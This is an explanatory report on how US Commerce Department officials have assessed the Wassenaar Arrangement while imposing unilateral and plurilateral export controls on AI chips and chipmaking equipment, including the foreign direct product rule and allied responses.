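# How US export control officials have judged the Wassenaar Arrangement for AI chips

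## What Wassenaar does and what US law asks of export control officials

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which 42 states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items whose export each will control. The dual-use list covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including electronics and computers. The Arrangement began work in 1996 and has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its members, which include Russia and the United States, make every decision by consensus. Since October 2022, however, the US Commerce Department has controlled exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines without Wassenaar's agreement. The officials responsible for those rules have sometimes described Wassenaar in public as no longer useful, and at other times have said they still needed it.

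An export control is usually a license requirement. A government publishes a list of items, and anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad must first apply for permission. In a chapter for a 2023 World Trade Organization volume, the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat says a licensing officer may weigh the destination country, the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the credentials of the buyer and the stated use. Officials can therefore approve or block the sale of a controlled item.

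Governments coordinate these lists because a buyer refused in one country may be able to buy from another. The country that refused then loses the sale without keeping the buyer from getting the goods, which people in the field call "damming half the river."

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States has coordinated its export controls with allies since 1949, first through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Most NATO members, along with Japan and Australia, used CoCom to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet Union, its allies, China and other communist states. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes CoCom as exclusive and informal. Its members kept its work largely out of public view, which made it easier for governments to take part when voters might have objected.

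The end of the Cold War took away CoCom's purpose. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's website, the 17 CoCom members agreed in November 1993 to replace it with something broader. CoCom ended on March 31, 1994, and its former members kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor. They admitted Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia in September 1995 and reached agreement that December in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not agree on every issue. It resumed in July, when 33 founding members adopted the basic document, the Initial Elements.

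Unlike its predecessor CoCom, which had a named adversary, the Wassenaar Arrangement "is not directed against any state or group of states." It also lacks CoCom's process for vetoing a member's exports, according to William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, in *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, a 2023 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Each government decides alone whether to grant a license. Members report certain transfers and refusals to one another every six months, but a refusal by one does not oblige the others to refuse a similar sale.

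The lists also have no legal force of their own. Brockmann and Héau call the commitments politically rather than legally binding in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A member that left a listed item uncontrolled would break a promise to the other members but would not breach a treaty.

This design makes Wassenaar hard to use for a policy aimed at one country. The members could agree that a type of chip is sensitive enough to need a license, but each would still decide for itself whether China may buy it. The US chip controls are mostly about that second decision.

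### Who is in and who is out

Russia and Ukraine are both founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, as are the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom. Nine states have joined since 1996: Croatia, Estonia, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico, Slovenia and South Africa. India was the most recent, in 2017.

Neither China nor Taiwan is a member. Taiwan's absence matters a good deal for AI chips, because factories there make advanced chips of the kind that the United States controls, and a Wassenaar listing would not bind Taiwan. However, Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch note in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's without being members.

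Adding or removing a Wassenaar member is hard. A candidate must show, among other things, that it makes or exports relevant goods and has effective export controls, and every existing member must agree to admit it. The arrangement has no procedure for removing a member, and Junusova and Reinsch argue that a removal would need the consent of all 42 states, including the one being removed.

### How an item reaches the list

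If the United States wants all Wassenaar members to control a new kind of chipmaking machine, work starts at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces dual-use export controls. Thea Kendler, then the Assistant Secretary in charge of export control policy, described the process to a House subcommittee in January 2024 (Kendler 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She said that BIS draws up proposals with help from five advisory committees, whose members come from industry, universities and government, and that the State, Defense and Energy Departments also take part.

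The proposal then goes to the Experts Group, made up of technical experts from the member states, which meets three times a year to discuss what the new entry would cover and why it deserves control. The group can only recommend entries to the Plenary, which includes every member and normally meets once a year, in December, to decide. Any member can block an entry by objecting. Members keep their deliberations confidential, so outsiders seldom learn from the Arrangement itself who objected. Reports that Russia has blocked US proposals come from officials speaking outside it.

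A new entry agreed in Vienna takes effect in a country only when its government puts it into national law, as BIS does by publishing a rule. Practice varies from country to country.

Junusova and Reinsch write that adding a new technology can take up to three years. They do not break the figure down, but it is plausible because a proposal that misses consensus one December has to wait until the next, and national rulemaking then takes more time.

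Wassenaar is slow, but its members do still agree on changes. Kendler told the subcommittee that they had adopted 31 US proposals in the previous three years. That figure includes removals, changed parameters and editorial corrections as well as new controls, and she did not say how many proposals had failed. Some of the changes adopted in this period were new controls. In 2022 members added supersonic flight technology and rim-driven motors for submarine propulsion, and updated an existing control on high-performance computers. In 2023 they added equipment for producing certain electronic components. Brockmann and Héau report that members could not agree that year on a set of controls on key emerging technologies, which they had been discussing for several years.

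Kendler said that some countries have long had laws that bar them from controlling technologies outside the established international regimes. If a Wassenaar proposal is blocked, these governments may have no legal way to act, even if they agree with the United States, which does not face this restriction.

### Multilateral, plurilateral, unilateral

Specialists sort export controls by the kind of agreement behind them, and they use the words more narrowly than most people do.

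A *multilateral* control is one that states have agreed in a standing export control regime. The 2022 control on rim-driven submarine motors is an example. The four main regimes are Wassenaar, which has the widest scope for dual-use goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group.

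A *plurilateral* control is one that like-minded states adopt in parallel, outside the regimes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 38 partners, including Taiwan, coordinated controls to deny Russia the technology it needed to rebuild its weapons. That coalition was nearly as large as Wassenaar, so size does not really distinguish plurilateral from multilateral groups. Casey distinguishes them by openness, with a multilateral regime admitting many kinds of state on stated conditions and a plurilateral group including only states whose interests are already closely aligned. By this usage, CoCom was plurilateral, although it had "Multilateral" in its name.

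A *unilateral* control is one that a state imposes alone. The US rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were unilateral when BIS issued them in October 2022. Reinsch writes that over the following months Washington obtained agreements from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to impose similar controls. Such agreements can turn a unilateral control into a plurilateral one even if Wassenaar never lists the item.

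### What Congress wrote into the law

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gave the executive branch its first permanent authority to control exports outside a declared emergency. Under the act's policy statement, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the United States is to take part in multilateral export control bodies and coordinate its controls with them. The statement reads, "Export controls that are multilateral are most effective."

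Congress was less supportive of unilateral controls than of multilateral ones, but it did not forbid them. It wrote in the statute that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally "less effective" at keeping those items from buyers. It also wrote that the use of unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests.

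Congress's doubt concerned goods that buyers can easily get from foreign sources, and US officials could argue that advanced AI chips were not such goods. Even chips made in Taiwan depend on American tools and software, so they can fall under the US foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with specified US technology. The other limit constrains officials even less, because an administration that restricts AI chips to slow China's military modernization can name a specific national security interest.

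ECRA also requires the President, in exercising the powers under the act, to seek the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations, so that their controls match American ones as far as possible. The provision does not require the United States to wait for their agreement before imposing a control.

For technologies that an interagency review identifies as "emerging and foundational" and essential to national security, Congress laid down an order of events, also in the U.S. Code:

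1. The Commerce Department establishes a control, which may be an interim one.
2. The Secretary of State proposes the technology to the relevant multilateral regime.
3. If the regime has not listed it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible US agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the unilateral control.

Here the United States imposes its own control first and then asks the regime to adopt it. Three years is also the upper estimate for a Wassenaar listing, so even a successful proposal could take the whole period. Congress did not make the control expire automatically if the regime fails to act.

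These provisions state a strong preference for multilateral controls but leave officials free to depart from it. Kendler read the act the same way in her testimony. The United States, she said, "is not constrained to act only within the four multilateral regimes," though acting alone "is not the preferred approach." Bypassing Wassenaar therefore does not in itself violate ECRA. It is harder to judge whether an official who does so made a serious effort to win other governments' support.

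### The officials who decide

Two posts at BIS matter most for that judgment. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security runs the bureau. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration works under the Under Secretary and oversees the staff who identify sensitive technologies, write control policy and review license applications. The Office of National Security Controls, which is part of Export Administration, handles the Wassenaar work, according to the bureau's *BIS leadership and offices* page. A second Assistant Secretary oversees enforcement.

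Alan Estevez was Under Secretary for most of the Biden administration. The Senate confirmed him on March 31, 2022, when BIS was already taking on the new Russia controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New BIS Chief Confirmed as Export Control Work Ramps Up* reports that he had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, much of it in logistics and procurement. He left in January 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who had been an Assistant Secretary of Commerce for trade enforcement in the first Trump administration, took over on March 13, 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*.

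Kendler became Assistant Secretary for Export Administration under President Biden on December 20, 2021. The post had been vacant since July 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022). President Trump nominated Landon Heid to succeed her and then withdrew the nomination, according to Congress.wiki's *Assistant Secretary of Commerce*. Steven Haines performed the duties of the job without holding the title before moving to a different Commerce post in June 2026.

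## What officials said Wassenaar can and cannot do

On May 25, 2022, less than two months after becoming head of BIS, Alan Estevez said that building a new export control regime was his top long-term priority, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce 'Dedicated' to Building New Export Control Regime, Head of BIS Says*. Speaking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he proposed to start with the 37 countries that had just joined in restricting exports to Russia, add "whoever else wants to join that club," and create "the digital export regime for the 21st century." Its main purpose would be to keep American and allied technology out of China's civil-military fusion, a policy that blurs the line between Chinese companies and the country's military programs.

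The Russia coalition was an awkward starting point for a regime aimed at China. Its members had come together in response to an invasion, and Estevez conceded at the same event that pulling out of Russia was "much easier than the Chinese scenario" for companies. By late July the United States had begun approaching allies about adding a fifth regime to the existing four, Fortnam (2022) reported in *New export control regime requirements*. Several former Commerce officials thought it should have only a few members, all producers of the technologies Washington wanted to keep from China, which would have made it much smaller than the one Estevez described. No fifth regime had been created when Estevez left office in January 2025.

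### The complaints

*Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), a speech given at Stanford University on November 9, contains the fullest case against relying on Wassenaar. Kendler said the export control regimes can be slow and that the need for unanimity complicates them. She also said Russia had hampered updates on emerging technologies at Wassenaar, and that the digital revolution had complicated strategies "built around the regulation of tangible goods."

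Some of the delay comes from US rulemaking. BIS published its rule carrying out the December 2022 plenary's decisions ten months later, on October 18, 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). BIS could shorten that step without anyone else's consent, but not the wait for the next plenary, which matters because AI chips change so fast. BIS revised its own 2022 chip controls after a year, whereas revising a Wassenaar entry would have needed another unanimous decision.

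In her January 2024 House testimony, Kendler was more even-handed about unanimity, saying it "can both help or hinder U.S. objectives." She did not explain how it helps, but the United States, like any member, can veto the removal of a control it wants to keep.

Her criticism of Russia became sharper with time. The House testimony did not repeat the Stanford remark about Russia hampering updates, but on March 28, 2024, Kendler (2024) told exporters at the bureau's Update conference that Russia had "stood in the way of new multilateral controls" for two years. Taken literally, that is too strong, because Wassenaar members agreed on new controls in both December 2022 and December 2023, including the one on submarine motors, and Russia must have gone along with them. The claim makes more sense if it refers to particular proposals. Estevez gave an example at Georgetown University, apparently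 in late 2023, when he said that the United States had quantum technology proposals at Wassenaar that Russia was not going to vote for (excerpted in WTTL's *Estevez at CSET*).

Kendler's complaint about tangible goods does little to explain the chip controls, because AI chips and the machines that make them are tangible goods. Wassenaar's lists also cover software and technology, so members can control intangible items too. The complaint has more force for AI models, which people can copy, and for computing power that customers rent over the internet without importing a chip.

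### The case for keeping it

Kendler said at Stanford and before the House subcommittee that the United States remained "deeply engaged" in the regimes. Her main reason was that some allies can legally control only the items a regime has listed. Without the regimes, she said, many of those allies would lack the powers and rules they have now.

The law firm Akin Gump (2022), in a paper on US and European controls, says that the EU and its member states can control items outside the regimes on basically three grounds: public security, including the prevention of terrorism; human rights; and "catch-all" rules for exports connected with weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo. A control meant to keep a rival from building better AI would fit only if a government read "public security" broadly. This is a real obstacle, but several European governments later found ways around it. With a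 Wassenaar listing, nearly all EU members can avoid the legal argument, because 26 of the 27 belong to the arrangement.

Kendler also pointed out that Wassenaar still produced results. Its members had adopted 31 US proposals in three years, a respectable number, but the period began more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and she did not say how many they adopted after it. Over the same three years, she said, members agreed on 24 proposals in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes both Russia and China, and only eight in the Australia Group, which does not include Russia. The regimes differ too much in scope for a strict comparison, but the figures suggest that a hostile member does not halt technical work.

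Wassenaar members, including Russia, agreed on controls for advanced chipmaking at their December 2021 plenary, two months before the invasion. They added design software for chips that use gate-all-around transistors, in which the control electrode surrounds the channel that carries current. Chipmakers use these transistors in their most advanced products. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*, the members also added two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond, and BIS put these controls into US law in August 2022. Two months later, BIS issued the AI chip rules unilaterally.

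By 2024, Estevez sounded more like Kendler. In his *Keynote Remarks* (2024) to the Update conference in March, he said the traditional regimes "play a key role in ensuring international support for our actions," but he also called for more flexibility than they allow. He did not repeat his call for a new regime. In May, an unnamed Commerce official said the United States was not ready to think about how to replace Wassenaar, although its export control officials were considering the next steps for multilateral cooperation, according to Inside Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes*.

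That caution followed from the legal problem. Junusova and Reinsch, writing for CSIS, point out that many countries rely on the Wassenaar dual-use lists, so dissolving the Arrangement could undermine their domestic law. Governments would have to rewrite their statutes before a replacement could do as much as Wassenaar does.

### A way around Russia's veto

Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling Russia, so officials looked for a way to act as if Russia had not voted. Estevez called this "consensus -1" at Georgetown, and others called it "Wassenaar minus one." Each government that supported a blocked proposal would put it into national law, using the text that the technical experts had already discussed. The governments would then still share a common description of the item, the most useful part of Wassenaar, without needing a vote.

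Kendler told the House subcommittee that she had formed an Office of International Policy within Export Administration, whose tasks included developing plurilateral controls on emerging technologies. At the Update conference, she promised new controls "stemming from 2022 and 2023" discussions at Wassenaar.

Several allies adopted national controls before the United States did. France imposed controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors on February 2, 2024, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Italy had added their own quantum and semiconductor controls by July. Estevez said in March that he was encouraged to see allies adopt controls that Russia had blocked and examine what legal powers they would need to act outside the regimes.

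BIS issued its own rule on September 6, 2024, covering quantum computing, semiconductor equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment the next day, and Japan expanded its controls on semiconductors and quantum computing the day after.

The American rule gave other governments a reason to adopt matching controls. It included a license exception that lets exporters ship without applying for a license if the destination has an equivalent control. If BIS and Japan both control a certain component for quantum computers, for example, a US company can send it to Japan without a license. The exception covered 24 technologies, but a country qualified only for those it controlled itself. Junusova and Reinsch report that Japan, Australia and nine European countries had adopted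 or announced matching controls.

Estevez had accepted the same principle for chips two years earlier. At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) event *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* on October 27, 2022, a questioner asked whether countries with similar controls would get an exemption like the one for partners in the Russia controls, and he said they would.

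No single government can veto this arrangement, and its members don't have to wait for Wassenaar's December plenary to act. Its main weakness is its small size. The eleven countries are about a quarter of Wassenaar's membership, and they did not include South Korea, a major chip producer, or India. Junusova and Reinsch also warn that the method depends on Washington and its partners knowing which companies make the relevant technologies. If these governments miss an important supplier, buyers can still get the goods from a country that has not joined.

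Separate national lists also caused a problem inside the European Union. Goods move freely between member states, so a company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, made this argument for a single EU list in 2024. A Commission white paper proposed a legal framework that would let member states adopt controls negotiated at Wassenaar even if Russia had vetoed them, and EU ministers discussed it that May.

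The Commission updated the EU dual-use list in September 2025, and the new version took effect on November 15. *Developments in Global Trade Controls*, a client update from the law firm Shibolet, says the changes keep the list in line with recent "decisions and commitments" under the regimes. The word "commitments" matters because a government can commit itself to a control that the full membership never adopts. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the regimes still made incremental updates to their control lists in 2025, despite the repercussions of the war in Ukraine.

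### Would removing Russia have been enough for AI chips?

Officials described the AI chip controls differently. "We do not yet have consensus," Kendler said at Stanford about both the advanced chips and the machines that make them, and she used the same words before the House subcommittee. She did not say that Russia had blocked these controls, and neither she nor Estevez said in these remarks whether the United States had ever proposed them at Wassenaar. She could have meant that a proposal had failed or that nobody had made one, and the members' confidentiality rules keep outsiders from finding out which. At Stanford she said the United States acted alone because "we could not wait."

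Estevez's remarks in October 2022 suggest that Russia was not the main obstacle. Three weeks after BIS issued the first chip rules, he called allied participation "a work in progress." He was seeking a deal through direct talks, and the moderator named the Netherlands and Japan as key countries in chipmaking equipment that had not yet followed the United States. Both belong to Wassenaar, so even if Russia had left that month, the United States would still have lacked the consent of two members it needed.

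In January 2024, Kendler testified that the other countries producing the most advanced equipment had by then adopted similar controls under their own regulations. She said the United States had "unique control" over the chips through its foreign direct product rule, "even without other countries formally joining us at this time." A vote without Russia might therefore have helped with equipment by then, but it probably would not have produced a listing for AI chips, because no other government had formally joined the American controls on them.

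Junusova and Reinsch report that European allies were also wary of controls that explicitly targeted China, because these could provoke Beijing and threaten trade and investment. In his March 2024 keynote, Estevez said that agreement on Russia had been easy because of the invasion, but that it was harder to reach on new technologies with mostly commercial uses. He said multilateral controls depend on "a shared threat perception." A government that does not see the threat can withhold its consent to a Wassenaar listing, just as Russia can. Even a unanimous listing would have left each member free to license sales to China.

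The same concern shaped Estevez's view of CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor. On January 14, 2025, days before Estevez left office, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked him how US security guarantees should relate to allies' export controls. Allen said CoCom had begun as the economic side of NATO, and that its members aligned their controls with Washington's partly in return for protection. Estevez called CoCom "a bad antecedent," though he saw some good in it. He said the Soviet economy had been separate from the West's, whereas China's is intertwined with those of the United States and its European and Asian allies. The transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, is dated 2024, but in it Estevez says the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule came out "yesterday."

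His answer is in tension with his May 2022 proposal, because a club of like-minded states formed to keep technology from one named rival would have looked much like CoCom. By 2025 he was recommending a less formal approach. He advised the incoming administration to keep negotiating with allies, whom he had found willing to discuss what they needed to control for their own protection.

### Kessler's turn away from the regimes

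Jeffrey Kessler, who succeeded Estevez, told the Senate in written testimony in February 2025 that diplomacy was "an important element of effective export controls." But in a closed meeting with BIS staff on March 27, he said the multilateral system had become "less effective and less relevant," and that the bureau should "pivot away" from organizations like Wassenaar and focus on competition with China. His remarks at the meeting come from a recording described in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025).

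Kessler's argument was mainly about time. He put the American technological lead over China at "something like 18 to 36 months" and refused to spend 12 of those months in talks. He meant the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating trade and technology policy, and possible discussions with Japan, neither of which includes Russia. Biden officials had treated talks among allies as the remedy for Wassenaar's failures, but Kessler saw them as part of the problem. He said Washington would decide which controls it wanted from allies and then "go and get it," with a plan ready in case they refused.

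Kessler stopped short of announcing a withdrawal. One official at the meeting noted that BIS had recently paused approvals for travel to Wassenaar and the other regimes. But Kessler said he had not formally rejected any request and was reviewing whether the trips were worth the money. He also said that moving away from multilateral institutions would be "a question of degrees."

William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, later described a much more complete break. In *Management Matters*, a spring 2026 CSIS column, he wrote that the bureau's leadership had announced that the administration would neither carry out Wassenaar's decisions nor attend its meetings. Reinsch is a strong critic of that leadership, and he did not say when or how it made the announcement.

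Wassenaar's members updated the control lists again at their plenary on December 3 and 4, 2025, according to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). If Reinsch is right, allied governments will write those changes into their laws, but the United States will not. BIS would also have given up what Kendler considered the most useful way to get new controls into allied law.

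## Controlling AI chips without consensus: the foreign direct product rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, two months before Wassenaar's next plenary. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials called the chip control "unilateral" and said that if a multilateral regime adopted controls on the same technology, BIS would replace its own control with those.

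For the chipmaking equipment, BIS also skipped the procedure that Congress had set for emerging technologies. It wrote that the need was too urgent for that procedure, which includes a public comment period. By skipping it, BIS avoided both a delay and ECRA's requirement that the Secretary of State propose controls on the technology to the relevant regime.

### What the rules covered

The October 2022 rule required a license to send China any chip above a set performance level, or any computer containing one. It also required a license for certain goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. For 28 Chinese organizations already under restrictions, including several national supercomputing centers,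 BIS extended the license requirement to more foreign-made goods. BIS expected the new chip controls to add about 1,600 license applications a year and would review most of them with a presumption of denial.

The rest of the rule was meant to keep China from making such chips itself. BIS added certain manufacturing machines to its control list. It also required a license for anything under US jurisdiction that was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips, and for Americans who helped such a factory. At CNAS three weeks later, Estevez gave the thresholds that made a factory "advanced":

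- logic chips, which do the calculating, at 14 nanometers and below (the figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller is newer);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers and below (half the spacing between repeated features on the chip);
- NAND, the memory used for storage, at 128 layers and above.

The controls did not cover older chips, at 28 nanometers and above. Estevez gave the ones in washing machines as an example. Officials could judge license applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

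BIS revised these controls in October 2023 with two rules, one for chips and one for equipment. The 2022 chip limit depended on a chip's processing speed and on how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so a company could stay under it by slowing the connections. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive AI model on one such chip, the H800. "We didn't get the parameter exactly right," Estevez said at CSIS in January 2025, adding that, as far as he knew, no one on his team had ever made a semiconductor. In the October 2023 chip rule, BIS switched to a measure of total processing power.

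The new chip rule kept the license requirement for all of China, according to the National Law Review, and BIS extended it to more groups of countries to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through intermediaries. The equipment rule covered more machines than before and applied to mainland China, Macau, and countries under a US arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered its critics on Wassenaar in its equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many companies and trade groups had objected that the 2022 controls were unilateral, and some argued that the existing Wassenaar controls were enough. One commenter wanted BIS to get Wassenaar's approval before any such control took effect. BIS replied that urgent security concerns required controls "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement." It added that it was still working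 with other US agencies to obtain formal regime agreement "for all new controls," including these.

This is the clearest official statement that the United States wanted Wassenaar to adopt the equipment controls, but it does not establish that anyone had submitted a proposal in Vienna. BIS also had a legal reason to write it, since the commenters were citing ECRA's preference for multilateral controls. The promise committed BIS to very little, because the response set no deadline for Wassenaar to act and the controls applied in the meantime.

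### From a Taiwanese factory to a US license

US export controls mostly apply to goods that leave the United States, but many AI chips are made abroad. BIS can control these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply even to goods that contain no American parts. The rule has several versions, each for a particular combination of goods and destinations. The October 2022 controls added versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and extended an older version that covers companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods.

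Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and hires TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. The version for advanced chips applies as follows:

1. The chip must reach the performance level in the US control list. If it falls short, this version does not apply, whatever tools TSMC uses.
2. The chip must have the right kind of American input. It qualifies if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. It also qualifies if TSMC's factory, or a major component of the factory, is itself the direct product of such technology. A single American etching machine on the production line can be enough.
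3. The seller must know that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or component that is going there. In US export law, "knowledge" includes having reason to know.
4. If all of this is true, TSMC needs a license from BIS to ship the chip, and BIS will presumably refuse it.

Estevez said at CNAS that, as a result, a chip that a Chinese company had designed and expected TSMC to make "cannot be fabbed at TSMC and sold back."

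The designer could need US permission even earlier, to send its files to Taiwan. The October 2022 rule also requires a license to send certain chip designs out of China if a company headquartered there developed them with specified American software. BIS advised foreign companies that receive such files to check that the sender had a license, because they may not lawfully do anything further with unlicensed files. BIS justified the requirement by pointing to earlier Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting China's military.

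The foreign direct product rule works without the agreement of Taiwan's government because TSMC has a great deal to lose by ignoring it. Estevez said BIS would use both civil and criminal penalties, and a chipmaker that relies on American machines would struggle to sustain a long fight with the government that controls their export.

The same transaction would be much harder to stop through Wassenaar. Even if all members, including Russia, agreed to list AI chips, the entry would not bind Taiwan. If Taiwan copied the entry into its own law, Taiwanese officials would decide whether TSMC could ship the chip to China, whereas BIS officials decide under the foreign direct product rule.

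### Why the United States went first

At CNAS, the moderator asked Estevez why the government had not let its talks with the Dutch and the Japanese run a little longer. "The timing just worked out, frankly," he said. The rule was ready, and the administration was willing to act alone "as a down payment." The rule gave the United States "skin in the game," which allies had kept telling American officials it should have too.

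Kendler gave a different reason at Stanford in November 2023, saying that the United States "could not wait." Estevez had also cited national security, but his answer about timing made the October date sound less urgent than she did. His reason was largely tactical. A down payment makes sense only if other governments are expected to contribute later, and he was sure they would, telling the audience he had "zero confidence" that there would *not* be a deal.

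Both officials acknowledged the case against acting alone. Kendler warned the Senate Banking Committee in May 2023 about "damming half the river," a phrase she credited to Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS. Estevez had made the same point at CNAS, saying that if he stopped an American company from shipping something available everywhere, "I'm really not doing anything."

Kendler said at Stanford, in effect, that the United States could cut off the whole supply of AI chips because its foreign direct product rule also covered chips made in Taiwan. A Chinese buyer who could not get a chip from Nvidia could not order an equivalent from TSMC instead. China could still smuggle chips or make its own, but it would have trouble finding a lawful supplier that made chips above the limit without American technology.

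Chipmaking equipment was different, because some of the most important machines come from foreign companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Estevez said that the roughly 11 American tools on the October 2022 list had no foreign competition, so acting alone would work for a while. But he accepted that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop rival tools in time, and he wanted a deal with their governments before they did.

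The early results are hard to interpret. In May 2023, Kendler cited as evidence of success that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had removed 14-nanometer manufacturing from the services on its website. By January 2025, Estevez was saying that Chinese factories made advanced chips despite the controls, by passing silicon repeatedly through older machines and accepting that many of the chips would fail. Allen said someone in touch with Huawei's supply chain had told him that only about 20 percent of the chips from SMIC's line worked, and that American-controlled deposition and etching tools were the bottleneck. Allen's account is secondhand, but it fits Estevez's view that the controls were a hurdle and not "a dead stop."

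### The bargain with allies

Estevez said at CNAS that he would not need the foreign direct product rule for countries that were exempted because they adopted similar controls. He wanted allied governments to restrict chipmaking equipment designed for logic chips at 14 nanometers and below, and equipment for the memory chips on his list.

Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023, and they took effect in July. The Netherlands published its own in June, covering some of ASML's lithography machines, and they took effect in September. Neither government named China in its rules or waited for a Wassenaar listing. Kendler was probably referring to these two countries when she said at Stanford that other producers of the most advanced equipment had adopted "similar controls," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar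 Chip Controls*.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology, despite these controls. It responded with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. The first applies to certain advanced machines going to Macau or to arms-embargoed countries, including China. The second covers a wider range of equipment but only for particular companies on the Entity List. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS added 140 organizations to that list on the same day and applied the second version to nine of them and to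 seven already listed.

The same rule controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor in AI hardware. It added eight entries to the US control list and revised eight more, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also replaced the 18-nanometer threshold for DRAM with limits on cell size and memory density, because manufacturers could increase memory density without crossing the old threshold.

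A foreign machine can fall under the new equipment rules if it contains just one chip made with American tools. BIS found such tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to treat any chip inside a listed machine as a warning sign that the rules apply. Modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, so without exemptions BIS could claim control over much of the equipment that ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China.

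BIS therefore wrote two main exemptions into the rule for advanced machines:

- A company does not need a US license if it ships from one of the places on a list that BIS attached to its regulations. BIS described their governments as members of multilateral regimes, naming Wassenaar as an example, that "have the authority to control key SME items of concern" (SME is semiconductor manufacturing equipment).
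- A company shipping from anywhere else is also exempt if that country has put equivalent controls on the machines.

Neither exemption applies to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by shipping from an exempt country.

The second exemption is the bargain Estevez described in 2022. The first is more generous, since BIS justified it by what the governments were able to control, not by whether they already matched every American control. Japan and the Netherlands fit the description of the first exemption. Taiwan doesn't because it belongs to none of the regimes, but it could qualify for the second by adopting equivalent controls.

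BIS had bypassed Wassenaar to control the machines, but in the first exemption it cited membership in the Arrangement as a reason to trust other governments. Membership alone cannot have been enough, since Russia is also a member. The more important condition was probably legal authority to control items outside the regimes, which many allies had lacked.

### Would companies design out American parts?

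Several companies and trade groups warned in their comments on the 2022 rule that foreign companies would avoid American law by no longer using American technology. They said BIS would then lose control over those companies' products, and American suppliers would lose sales. A questioner made the same argument to Estevez at CNAS.

Estevez replied that BIS always assessed the risk, and that with agreements between governments, "that problem goes away." If the Netherlands controls a machine under Dutch law, ASML gains nothing by removing the American parts, because it still needs a Dutch license. This is a good answer for equipment from countries that have joined the controls, but a weaker one for AI chips, because as late as January 2024 no other government had formally joined the American controls on them.

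The chip controls are hard to avoid because American tools are hard to replace. To escape them, TSMC would have to do without those tools throughout an advanced production line, which would be far harder than changing a parts supplier. Equipment makers would also have difficulty escaping the December 2024 rule, because they would need chips for their machines that were made without any American tools. But as BIS claims control over more of the world's production in this way, foreign companies and governments have more reason to look for alternatives.

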